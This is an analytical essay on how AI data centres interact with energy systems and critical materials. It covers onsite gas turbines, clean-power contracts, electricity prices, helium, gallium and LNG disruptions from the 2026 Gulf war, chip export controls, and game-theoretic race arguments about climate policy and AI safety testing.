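The 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants that the IEA expects to power data centres by 2030 will include many spare turbines. A gas turbine is available for only 85 to 95 per cent of the year, while data centres typically aim to have power for at least 99.999 per cent of it. A 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. The many plants on a grid back one another up, so onsite generation probably uses more of the scarce equipment for the same amount of computing.

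The spare turbines are expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that at 85 per cent availability, power from an American onsite plant costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial users in Louisiana and Texas. Developers who accept such a price clearly value speed very highly, but they may not get it, because the turbines take about five years to arrive.

AI also makes onsite plants harder to run. In one case, demand from a block of training servers jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a gas turbine to follow without batteries. Satellite images of 50 gigawatts of planned plants show that completed capacity did not grow between February 2025 and February 2026. Spencer and Singh expect onsite projects to cover only 6 to 13 per cent of the growth in American data-centre capacity by 2030, so most new data centres will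 still compete with other users for grid connections.

### What clean-power contracts have delivered

Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. In the United States, data centres have accounted for about 65 per cent of the volume over the past five years. In Europe, they contracted nearly 15 TWh in 2025, ten times as much as in 2021.

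These figures are consistent with either effect. A wealthy customer with a long contract makes it easier for a solar developer to borrow money. But the World Economic Forum (2025) warns that such deals could price out smaller buyers and create a "two-speed transition", in which technology companies get clean power while transport and heavy industry wait for it.

Pull-forward is more plausible for technologies that few other companies will buy. The first reactors of a new design are expensive because engineers and suppliers are still learning how to build them. If technology companies pay for those first reactors, later customers may get cheaper ones. The table lists some of the contracts that Spencer and Singh describe, with their status in April 2026.

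| Buyer and supplier | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation: restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island | 835 MW | Restart planned for 2027 |
| Amazon and Talen: Susquehanna nuclear plant | up to 1,920 MW | Existing plant |
| Meta with Oklo, TerraPower and Vistra: nuclear power | over 6 GW | Existing and planned reactors |
| Google and Ormat: geothermal power | up to 150 MW | Contract for new capacity |
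| Meta and Sage Geosystems: next-generation geothermal power | up to 150 MW | Contract for new capacity |
| All announced small reactors for data centres | 45 GW | First reactors expected around 2030 |

The largest number in the table, 45 GW, is the least certain. The IEA describes it as conditional agreements, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. A conditional promise to buy power may help a reactor company attract investors, but it doesn't pay for a reactor. The Amazon contract is firmer, but it doesn't itself add clean power because the plant was already running, whereas the restart at Three Mile Island would add some.

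Batteries have progressed further. Data centres already have about 5 GW of onsite battery storage, not counting emergency backup, and Spencer and Singh expect 20 to 25 GW by 2030. They also project that renewable generation for data centres will grow by more than 200 TWh between 2025 and 2030, while gas generation more than doubles to about 340 TWh, so clean electricity contracts can easily coexist with growing gas use.

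### New power plants near American data centres

Heiss, Sautner and Schmid (2026), in *Powering AI*, tested what kind of power plants data centres attract. They divided the United States into squares 100 kilometres wide and compared the tenth with the most data-centre capacity against the rest, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suddenly raised expectations of data-centre demand. If investment in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, data centres caused any gap that opened after the release.

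Developers announced considerably more new capacity in the squares with data centres, most of it solar power and battery storage. Announcements of onsite gas plants rose slightly, but announcements of gas plants on the grid fell by about as much. The renewable projects were concentrated around data centres whose operators had made net-zero pledges, and the gas projects around data centres whose operators had not.

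This is the best evidence for pull-forward, but the method can't detect crowding out at a national scale. If a developer moves a planned solar farm from Kansas to Virginia, the study records an increase near data centres although the national total hasn't changed. If data centres make transformers scarcer everywhere, the shortage affects both groups similarly and doesn't show up in the comparison. The study also counts announced projects, many of which may never be built, and it does not cover decisions to keep old plants open. The World Economic Forum notes that several American utilities have postponed closing fossil-fuel plants to meet demand from data centres. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that less wealthy electricity users could lose out.

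### Electricity prices

The IEA argues that data centres need not raise everyone's electricity bills. Paying for power plants and grids usually makes up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of an electricity system, and these costs change little with how much electricity people use. A new customer can therefore reduce what each existing customer pays towards them.

For example, suppose a region's plants and power lines cost $5 billion a year and its customers use 100 TWh a year, so they must be charged $50 per megawatt-hour to cover these costs. A data centre then uses another 10 TWh a year. If existing plants and lines can supply this, the charge falls to about $45. If the utility has to spend another $1 billion a year on new plants and lines, the charge rises to about $55. If the extra spending is $500 million a year, the charge stays at $50, but it rises to about $52 if the data centre uses only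 6 TWh instead of the expected 10.

The IEA's optimism therefore depends on the system having spare capacity or timely new investment, the data centre using most of the capacity it reserves, and regulators dividing the costs fairly. Data centres often do not meet the second condition. Those of large technology companies use an average of 75 per cent of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared ones use 57 per cent, according to Electric Power Research Institute figures cited by Spencer and Singh.

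Retail prices fit the IEA's argument, since American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally did not have larger price increases. However, the comparison does not adjust for fuel prices, taxes or subsidies, and cheap electricity may have attracted new demand. State averages could also hide increases near clusters of data centres. Pressure on prices is still growing, and in its *Artificial intelligence* overview the IEA expects data centres to cause almost half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030.

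The evidence of an effect is clearer in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia's large cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and in the two most recent auctions that Spencer and Singh cover, the price reached its legal limit. PJM's independent market monitor identified expected demand from data centres as a key cause, although slow connections for new plants and changes to the auction rules also contributed. Because expected demand raises the price, customers could pay for capacity to serve data centres that are never built, especially since developers often apply for connections in several places.

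In Texas, applications from large users to connect to the grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand was 85 GW. Yet in March 2026, the prices traders agreed for Texan power to be delivered up to 2030 were roughly flat. Traders apparently expect new supply to keep pace, or doubt that most of these projects will be built.

### Local opposition and flexible data centres

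Communities oppose data centres partly because they are concerned about bills and the local environment. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents helped to block or delay 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Spencer and Singh. Many projects are near large populations. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres that American developers are building, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Opposition can slow the AI build-out, but it may also send a project to a region with a dirtier grid.

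Regulators can address the dispute over costs with special tariffs for large users, which can require a data centre to pay for the capacity it reserves even if it uses less. This would protect other customers in the example of the 6 TWh data centre. Upfront deposits and rules that withdraw unused grid capacity discourage speculative applications. Ireland increasingly requires new large users to locate next to power plants, and Singapore stopped approving data centres for several years.

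Another approach is to connect data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is short of it. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for a few hours of very high demand. In 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could accommodate 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users gave up an average of 0.25 per cent of their maximum annual electricity use. Spencer and Singh report a similar finding from the IEA, that existing systems would have room for all the data-centre capacity it expects by 2035 if data centres could be flexible for 0.1 to 1 per cent of the hours in a year.

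A data centre can draw less power from the grid by running on batteries or its own generators, by cooling less, or by moving or postponing computing tasks. The last option is difficult for companies that rent out space, because they often don't know what their tenants' servers are doing and may owe penalties for interruptions. Flexible connections would ease the competition for turbines and transformers. But they don't make the electricity clean, and if they let companies build more data centres sooner, emissions could still rise.

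### When more clean power leads to more fossil power

Arguments about crowding out usually take the electricity demand of data centres as given. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, instead let it depend on the supply of clean power. In their model, a policymaker first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI. A company then chooses the capability of its AI system, *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow:

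value to customers = θ × *x*^λ

energy needed = *k* × *x*^(1 + α)

Here θ is the value of the best possible system and *k* is the energy it needs. The exponents λ and 1 + α determine how quickly value and energy grow with capability. Renewable power is cheaper than fossil power but limited, so the company uses it first and buys fossil power for any remaining demand.

The outcome depends largely on whether the exponent for energy use (1 + α) or the exponent for value (λ) is larger. Gui and Dai estimate 1 + α at 2.467, so doubling a system's capability takes about 5.5 times as much energy. They estimate λ at 3.46 for the United States, so doubling capability makes the system 11 times as valuable. Because value grows faster than energy use, a company that can profitably use fossil power at all will go straight to the best possible system, which they call market-led scaling. For the European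 Union, they estimate λ at 1.98, so doubling capability makes the system less than four times as valuable. The company then stops when further improvement would cost more in energy than it earns, which they call resource-led scaling.

Under market-led scaling, adding clean power can increase emissions. If fossil power is expensive enough, a company with little clean power builds nothing. With somewhat more, it builds a system that uses exactly the clean supply. Once the clean supply passes a threshold, the company builds the best possible system and covers the shortfall with fossil power. Under resource-led scaling, new renewable capacity first replaces fossil power and then supports a more capable system without emissions.

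In the model, the policymaker values AI partly because it helps people adapt to climate damage. The model assumes that the best system reduces this damage by 15 per cent, so AI becomes more valuable as the climate gets worse. If scaling is market-led, the policymaker may provide enough clean power to make the best system profitable and then stop, because replacing the last fossil power costs more than it is worth. Gui and Dai call this the "adaptation trap". If scaling is resource-led, the company expands only when energy is cheap, so a policymaker who wants more AI has a reason to build enough clean capacity to power all of it. This is the "adaptation pathway".

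The case based on American data starts in the trap. The best system is worth $109 billion, and powering it entirely from fossil fuels would cost about $29 billion. The company therefore builds it regardless of the clean supply, and renewable contracts cover 0.6 per cent of its energy. Clean supply would influence the company's choice only if fossil power cost almost four times as much, roughly enough to use up all the revenue. In the Chinese case, renewables cover about 72 per cent of the energy. In the European case they cover all of it, but the system reaches a capability of only 0.585.

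Some remedies can backfire. In the Chinese case, if AI makes renewable capacity 10 per cent cheaper to build, the trap begins at a 38 per cent lower level of climate damage, because cheaper clean power makes the best system more attractive. Carbon prices and clean-power requirements work better because they make fossil-powered computing more expensive. Competition between AI companies can also help by reducing their profit margins, but not if the market is very lucrative.

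The model's logic is more convincing than its numbers. Each regional estimate of λ rests on three annual observations, and Gui and Dai acknowledge that other methods can reverse the Chinese and European classifications, though not the American one. The American result of 0.6 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the real market, where data-centre companies have signed renewable contracts equal to almost half of the sector's electricity use. The company in the model maximises only profit, whereas real companies have made net-zero pledges that appear to affect what gets built near their data centres. It is also doubtful that adaptation needs the most capable AI, since a flood forecast may depend more on good local data than on a frontier model.

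The trap is still a feedback loop. Emissions worsen the climate, a worse climate makes AI more valuable for adaptation, and more AI causes more emissions. Climate change can affect AI this way without damaging data centres or causing political strain. The calibrated Chinese case, however, enters the trap at 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide above the chosen baseline, and the rise in concentration between 2020 and 2025 alone corresponds to about 103 billion tonnes. At that level, further climate damage changes neither the amount of AI nor its emissions in any of the four cases that Gui and Dai examine, so the loop gain for additional warming is zero.

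## Materials and fuels that AI and clean energy both need

Turbines, transformers and chips depend on metals, gases and fuels that often come from very few producers. Manufacturers use the metal gallium, for example, in power electronics and some kinds of chip. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres could need up to 10 per cent of today's gallium supply by 2030, and that China refines 95 per cent of that supply.

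A supply disruption can slow both AI and clean energy if they need the same material, such as copper, or different materials from the same place. Qatar's gas plants, for example, produce helium for chip factories and liquefied natural gas (LNG) for power stations. Clean energy needs almost no helium, but an attack on those plants affects both chip production and the fuels that countries burn.

The table compares demand from each sector. The 2030 figures are IEA estimates, given as shares of total 2024 demand and reported in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. The helium figures come from *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey.

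| Supply | AI's share of demand | Clean energy's demand | Who controls supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 11% for data centres in 2030 | Some power electronics, a few solar cells | China |
| Rare earths | 3% for data centres in 2030 | Main source of growth | China |
| Copper | 2% for data centres in 2030 | Main source of growth, with power grids | Latin America in mining, China in smelting |
| Lithium and graphite | Small | Main source of growth | China in refining |
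| Helium | Part of the 17% of US use that covers chips, optical fibre and controlled atmospheres | None listed | United States (43%) and Qatar (33%) |
| LNG | Indirect, through electricity | None, but it competes with coal and renewables | Qatar, the United States and Australia |

### Gallium and other refined minerals

Most gallium is a by-product of aluminium production. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*, another US Geological Survey summary). Nobody mines bauxite for its gallium, so a higher gallium price leads to little extra mining. Refiners can recover more gallium from the ore they already process, but they need special equipment, and the IEA finds that only one or two companies supply the equipment for producing very pure gallium.

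Data centres would need roughly 90 tonnes of gallium a year, about a tenth of the 900 tonnes or so that the world produced in 2025. At the average price of American imports, $580 per kilogram, that would cost about $52 million. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, so they could pay many times the current price. This would take little gallium from clean energy, because most solar panels use silicon. A gallium shortage would mainly threaten chips and military electronics.

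China's position also depends on choices other countries made. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China could produce about 120 tonnes a year, more than data centres are likely to need, but they produced only about 9 tonnes in 2025. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016, and their plants may be slow to restart.

China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. The ban made the metal more expensive for American buyers, with the average price rising by about 30 per cent in 2025, but American imports more than doubled that year, to 25 tonnes. China makes 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, so much of the imported metal probably came from China through other countries.

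Controls on rare earths did more damage, and clean energy is more exposed to them than AI is. Electric cars and many wind turbines contain rare-earth magnets. When China introduced controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers slowed or temporarily stopped production, according to the IEA. The main problem was getting the magnets, because carmakers can't finish a car without them. A tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car.

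### Copper and battery materials

Copper is used in cables, motors and transformers. Data centres could need 512,000 tonnes of it in 2030. The IEA expects world demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, mostly because of power grids and new technologies, and expects supply in 2035 to fall 25 per cent short of demand. If data centres accounted for 2 per cent of demand in 2035, removing their demand entirely would still leave a shortfall of over 23 per cent. AI's direct share is too small to affect the shortfall much, although the estimate for data centres may leave out the copper in power lines and power plants that utilities build for them.

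AI and clean energy also depend on copper smelters for other metals. Smelters that process copper, zinc and lead recover much of the world's tellurium, used in some solar panels, and some of its germanium, used in optical fibre. China's share of copper smelting capacity rose from about 15 per cent in 2005 to 50 per cent in 2025. Smelters now compete so hard for ore that the standard fee they charge miners fell to zero in 2026, and those outside China use less than 70 per cent of their capacity. If more smelters outside China close, both sectors will depend more on China for these by-products.

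Data centres use far less battery capacity than electric cars. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which would store at most 100 GWh if they could run for four hours. Carmakers already install about ten times that much every year. AI therefore has little effect on lithium prices, but a disruption to battery supply could still affect AI, because training servers need batteries to smooth sudden swings in their power demand. In October 2025, China announced export controls on battery materials and battery-making equipment, which could delay both data centres and electric cars.

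### The 2026 war in the Gulf

The 2026 war by the United States and Israel against Iran was the largest recent test of these supply chains. On 2 March, QatarEnergy, Qatar's state gas company, stopped producing LNG and related products after attacks on two industrial sites, according to the company statement in S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf.

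Missiles then did lasting damage to Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas site, on 18 and 19 March. QatarEnergy said the strikes hit two of its 14 LNG production lines and removed 17 per cent of its export capacity, and that repairs would take three to five years (S&P Global, *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes*, 2026). The company also reported much lower output of helium and sulphur, according to a stock-exchange notice quoted in Arab News' *QatarEnergy says it needs to declare force majeure on some LNG contracts*.

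The world temporarily lost nearly 20 per cent of its LNG supply, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). If almost all of that was Qatari, the lasting damage affects about 3 per cent of world supply. New export plants, particularly in North America, helped to replace the lost supply.

Sulphur is the clearest case of one disruption reaching both sectors. Half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through Hormuz. Producers use sulphuric acid, made from sulphur, to extract copper, lithium, cobalt, nickel and rare earths from ore. In May, after sulphur became scarce, China restricted its exports of the acid, and prices surged. The IEA found that acid then cost producers of some minerals more than energy did.

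### Which fuels replaced the gas

Expensive gas led several Asian and European countries to burn more coal. In its mid-2026 update, the IEA expects gas-fired generation to stay roughly flat this year and carbon dioxide emissions from electricity to rise by 1 per cent. Power stations emit roughly 14 billion tonnes a year, so the rise is about 140 million tonnes, around three-quarters of what the world's data centres emit in a year. The war caused only part of the rise, because the weather also increased coal and oil use.

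Electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30 per cent higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. They hardly changed in the United States, which produces its own gas. The shock therefore did little to slow the AI build-out there, which is the largest, but Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported LNG, had to cut their electricity use.

There is little evidence yet that the war sped up the growth of renewable power. Renewables did reduce the damage, and in Australia wholesale prices fell by about 45 per cent, partly because of strong renewable output and new batteries. But the IEA expects solar output to grow by about 600 TWh in 2026, the same as in 2025. Most of the solar farms behind that growth were under way before the war, and any that developers start because of it will show up in later figures. The IEA expects emissions from electricity to level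 off in 2027.

### Attacks on data centres

The war also hit data centres. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Customers lost banking and payment services (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

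Drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again later in March, and the company asked customers to move their computing elsewhere. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the attack in the Emirates was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American company's data centre. The attacks probably had little effect on AI worldwide, since companies can move much of their work to other regions, but they could have a larger effect on where companies build. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggests that the war may influence where data centres are located and which fuels power them.

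### Helium for chip factories

Helium collects underground with natural gas, and some gas plants separate it for sale. Chip factories use it to cool silicon wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that helium has no workable substitute in these uses and that its price rose by 40 to 100 per cent after the attacks.

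Asian chip makers were badly exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports, a category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Estimates for South Korea conflict, but all are high enough to make a sudden stop serious. Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, cites a trade association's figure of nearly 65 per cent from Qatar alone. Barclays puts purchases from all the Gulf states, including Qatar, at 55 per cent, according to Industrial Info Resources' *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*.

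The shutdown at first removed about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply, but a consultant cited by Industrial Info Resources expected a loss of only about 11 per cent over 2026 as a whole. Welding, diving and lifting gas for balloons and airships account for 30 per cent of American helium use, and Goodin notes that other gases can replace helium in at least some of these uses, which would leave more for chip makers. Chip makers can also outbid most other customers, because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip.

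In March, the Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix said it had enough stock and several suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expected no significant short-term effect. Both companies had reason to reassure their customers, and their statements were expectations rather than production figures. The 2026 shortage of memory chips for AI began before the war.

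Supply routes did adjust. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July, buyers in all three places were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* that China temporarily banned helium exports that month. China produces less than 2 per cent of the world's helium, so the ban probably mattered more as a sign of official concern than as a loss of supply.

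### Taiwan's chips and electricity

Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including most leading AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips only for other companies, so firms that design competing chips can share the same factories. An advanced factory can cost more than $20 billion and has to run nearly full to pay for itself. The company with the most orders can best afford to build the next one, and its engineers get more practice at reducing defects. Suppliers and skilled workers have also gathered near TSMC's Taiwanese factories. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona too, but it usually introduces its newest methods in Taiwan first.

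Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy. Gas generates 40 to 50 per cent of its electricity and coal most of the rest. Its last working nuclear reactor closed in May 2025. All the imported gas arrives by ship as LNG, and before the war between a quarter and a third of it came from Qatar. Taiwan's tanks hold only about eleven days' supply. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity.

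When Qatar stopped exporting, Taiwan could still bid for American or Australian gas, which it could not do in a blockade. If gas provided 45 per cent of Taiwan's electricity and the tanks were full when a blockade began, the stock would last 11 days. Halving gas-fired generation from the first day would extend that to 22 days, but would immediately cut total electricity by more than a fifth. Once the gas ran out, Taiwan would lose the full 45 per cent, and later the coal would run out too.

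A brief power cut at a chip factory can ruin many wafers at once, and each wafer takes months and hundreds of steps to process. Even if the government gave chip factories priority for electricity over homes and other industries, a blockade could stop deliveries of chemicals and spare parts and might prevent finished chips from being shipped out.

AI companies would soon lose most of their supply of new advanced chips. Existing data centres would keep running but would be much harder to expand. Clean energy would probably suffer less, because solar equipment and electric cars mostly use older kinds of chip that several countries make, although a shortage of such chips stopped car factories in 2021.

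The closure of Hormuz during the Gulf war cut the supply of LNG, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would cut demand. Ships could take the island's cargoes to other buyers, which could make gas cheaper elsewhere. But if fighting also threatened shipping to Japan and South Korea, two of the largest LNG importers, they might burn more coal, as several countries did in 2026.

### Export controls on chips and minerals

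Governments can also create shortages on purpose. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China since 2022. In December 2024, after the United States expanded those restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban was widely seen as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 followed new American tariffs instead.

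China extended the controls in October 2025 to cover foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. The IEA estimates that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of all the production the controls might affect, not a forecast of losses, and companies with stocks or other suppliers would lose much less. The threat is still powerful because a shortage of very cheap minerals can hold up the production of very valuable goods.

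Both sides then agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but it still prohibits sales to American military users. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027. The pause on the rare-earth controls ends on 10 January. Days before the extension, the United States had announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

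If China responds to those rules with new limits on rare earths or battery materials, a dispute over AI chips could harm carmakers and wind-turbine makers. AI would then slow clean energy even though data centres use few of these minerals. The small shares in the table are a poor guide to this effect, because it depends on which exports a government chooses to restrict.

### Whether scarcity causes conflict

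Economists usually respond to fears that AI and clean energy will push states into fighting over scarce minerals by arguing that high prices encourage people to use less, recycle more and open new mines. Carmakers have reduced their need for cobalt by switching to batteries without it. The IEA's projected copper shortfall for 2035 fell from 30 to 25 per cent in a year as new mine projects advanced, mainly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. The agency also expects recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from around 10 per cent to nearly 20 per cent by 2040.

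However, prices adjust supply slowly and sometimes badly. Investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025, and lithium companies cut theirs by around 40 per cent after years of low prices. The price of lithium then more than doubled. Refineries outside the leading refining country cost 20 to over 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. Gallium recently cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which should attract new producers, but they could go bankrupt if China lifted its export controls and prices fell.

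Governments can reduce that risk fairly cheaply. The IEA estimates that countries other than the leading supplier could keep stockpiles of eleven high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. Building separate supply chains for rare-earth magnets would take longer and cost about $60 billion over ten years.

In the 2025 and 2026 cases, conflict mostly caused scarcity rather than resulting from it. War cut off helium and gas, and a trade dispute made gallium expensive even though the world had nearly twice the production capacity it used. Scarcity did lead China to restrict exports of sulphuric acid and helium, which protected its own industries but left less for other countries. Such restrictions can worsen relations between states, but they are much weaker evidence that shortages lead to war.

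## How rivalry between states affects climate policy and AI safety

Rivalry between states over AI has led to shortages and export controls. Governments also cite it as a reason to build power stations quickly and to avoid regulating AI companies. If rivalry is in fact the reason for these policies, it could make both climate change and AI more dangerous.

### The race argument

The argument has four premises:

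1. The country that leads in AI gains economic and military power over its rivals.
2. Leading takes a lot of new electricity, and soon.
3. Limits on fossil power or on AI development slow the country that adopts them.
4. No country can rely on its rivals to adopt the same limits.

It follows that each country will relax both kinds of limit, even if all of them would be better off keeping them.

American administrations of both parties have accepted much of this. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to speed up AI infrastructure because competitors were already "racing to take the lead" (Federal Register, 2025). The Trump administration opened *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, by declaring a race for "global dominance". The plan's main reason, as quoted by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will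 set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

The premise about electricity fits the United States better than China. American companies have the best chips and the most data centres, but they often wait years for power. China has plenty of power, but American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. Electricity still helps China make up for less efficient chips by running more of them.

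The value of leading in AI is harder to judge. A six-month lead would matter a great deal if the first country with a very capable system could stop others from catching up, but much less if rivals could copy the system within a year.

### A game with two countries

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to limit fossil power for data centres. If both limit it, each scores 0. A country that relaxes its limits alone builds AI faster and gains a lead worth 5, while its rival loses 5. Each country that relaxes its limits also causes climate damage that lowers both countries' scores by 3.

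| | B limits | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | A 0, B 0 | A −8, B 2 |
| A relaxes | A 2, B −8 | A −6, B −6 |

A does better by relaxing whether B limits fossil power (2 instead of 0) or relaxes too (−6 instead of −8). B faces the same choice, so both relax and end up at −6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever the lead is worth more to a country than the damage it suffers from its own emissions.

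Even a decade of emissions from all the world's data centres would barely change the global temperature, and each country suffers only part of the harm. For any one country, even a small lead in AI would outweigh its share of that harm. But because the warming is so small, relaxing limits on data centres alone does little damage. The larger danger to the climate is that governments use the AI race to justify burning more coal and gas across the whole economy.

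The countries can escape the dilemma if they play repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its limits until the other relaxes, and then relaxes its own for good. A country that breaks the deal gains 2 once and loses 6 in every later round. If it values each round *w* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 6*w*/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 2 whenever *w* is above 0.25. However, each country must be able to see what its rival is doing, and there must be later rounds. A government that expects the first country with very powerful AI to win permanently has little reason to keep its limits.

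### When clean power is faster

The table covers the case where fossil power is the quickest way to run more chips. Suppose instead that solar farms and batteries are quicker, so a country that chooses clean power while its rival chooses fossil power gains a lead worth 2. Climate damage stays the same.

| | B chooses clean | B chooses fossil |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses clean | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B −5 |
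| A chooses fossil | A −5, B −1 | A −6, B −6 |

Now A and B each prefer clean power whatever the other does. They would choose it even if neither cared about the climate, because clean power gives a state the lead. The race argument then supports climate policy instead of weakening it.

Biden's order reached the same conclusion from similar premises. According to the text published by GovInfo, new AI infrastructure "must be matched with new, clean electricity generation resources", partly so data centres would not take clean power from other users. Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

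Clean power may well be the faster choice in much of the United States. According to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, a new gas plant takes at least five years to build because of equipment backlogs. The US Energy Information Administration reported in early 2026 that developers planned to add 86 GW of large plants and batteries that year, including about 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries and only about 6 GW of gas. But a developer who already owns gas turbines can get power sooner than one who is waiting for a power line, so the faster choice varies by site.

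The reversal also depends on countries having to choose between clean power and fossil fuels. In practice, a government that wants as much electricity as possible can build both solar farms and gas plants. Clean power that can be built quickly then reduces emissions only if it can meet most of the demand, or if it is so cheap that nobody wants power from other sources.

### Why faster clean power may not make AI safer

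The first table can also describe AI safety if "limits" means testing each new system thoroughly and "relaxes" means skipping some tests. If only one country skips tests, it gains a lead worth 5, and the risk of an accident lowers both countries' scores by 3. These scores are the same as before, and running the computers on solar power would not change them.

Supplying power to data centres faster could increase the pressure to cut testing short. Suppose a company finishes a model in January but its next data centre has no power until July. It can test the model for six months without delaying the next one. If solar panels and batteries bring the data centre online in March, the company can test for only two months before further testing sets it back in the race.

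The size of the harm matters more for AI than for climate, because a country suffers only a small share of the damage from its own emissions, while a serious loss of control over AI could do great harm to the country that caused it. Suppose that each country that skips safety tests harms both countries by 7 instead of 3, and that skipping them alone gives a country a lead that gains it 5 and loses its rival 5. A country that skips tests alone then ends up at −2, compared with 0 if both test. If its rival has already skipped them, it ends up at −12 by testing and −14 by skipping, so both countries would test without a treaty. People who disagree about whether a country can safely slow down alone are therefore often disagreeing about how likely a disaster is and how much a lead is worth.

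### What the United States has done

The American record includes some measures that follow from the race argument and others that the administration would probably have taken without it.

| Measure | Main official reason | Likely without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Coal order, April 2025 | Prosperity, security and rising demand | Mostly yes |
| Delays to coal-plant closures, from May 2025 | Risk of blackouts | Probably |
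| Faster permits for data centres, July 2025 | Winning the AI race | No |
| Coal contracts for military sites, February 2026 | Reliable power for defence | Probably |
| Permitting law, December 2026 | Energy supply and prices | Uncertain |

Trump's coal order names AI data centres and manufacturing as sources of demand that coal will help to meet (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave three government departments 60 days to identify regions where coal plants could power AI. But its provisions on federal land, finance and exports do not mention AI, and exported coal cannot power data centres in the United States.

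Trump's administration tried hard to help coal in his first term, before the AI boom, so it did not need a race with China to try again. In 2017 it ended a pause on new coal leases on federal land. It also proposed extra payments for coal and nuclear plants in the name of reliability, but federal regulators rejected the proposal in January 2018. The February 2026 order follows the same pattern. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens United States National Defense* (2026) justifies long-term contracts with coal plants by the need for uninterrupted power at military bases.

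The Department of Energy has delayed coal closures by issuing orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an emergency power. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Successive orders of about 90 days have kept it available, and the latest runs until 12 February 2027, according to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Other orders cover coal units in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the department had stalled the closure of at least 4.4 GW of coal capacity. It adds that the first of these orders used the power in a new way, because the grid operators had not asked for help.

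The Department of Energy claims a much larger effect in *Energy Secretary Saves Midwest from Losing Critical Coal Generation* (2026), saying that more than 17 GW of coal capacity was saved from closing in 2025. That total probably includes plants whose owners changed their plans without an order.

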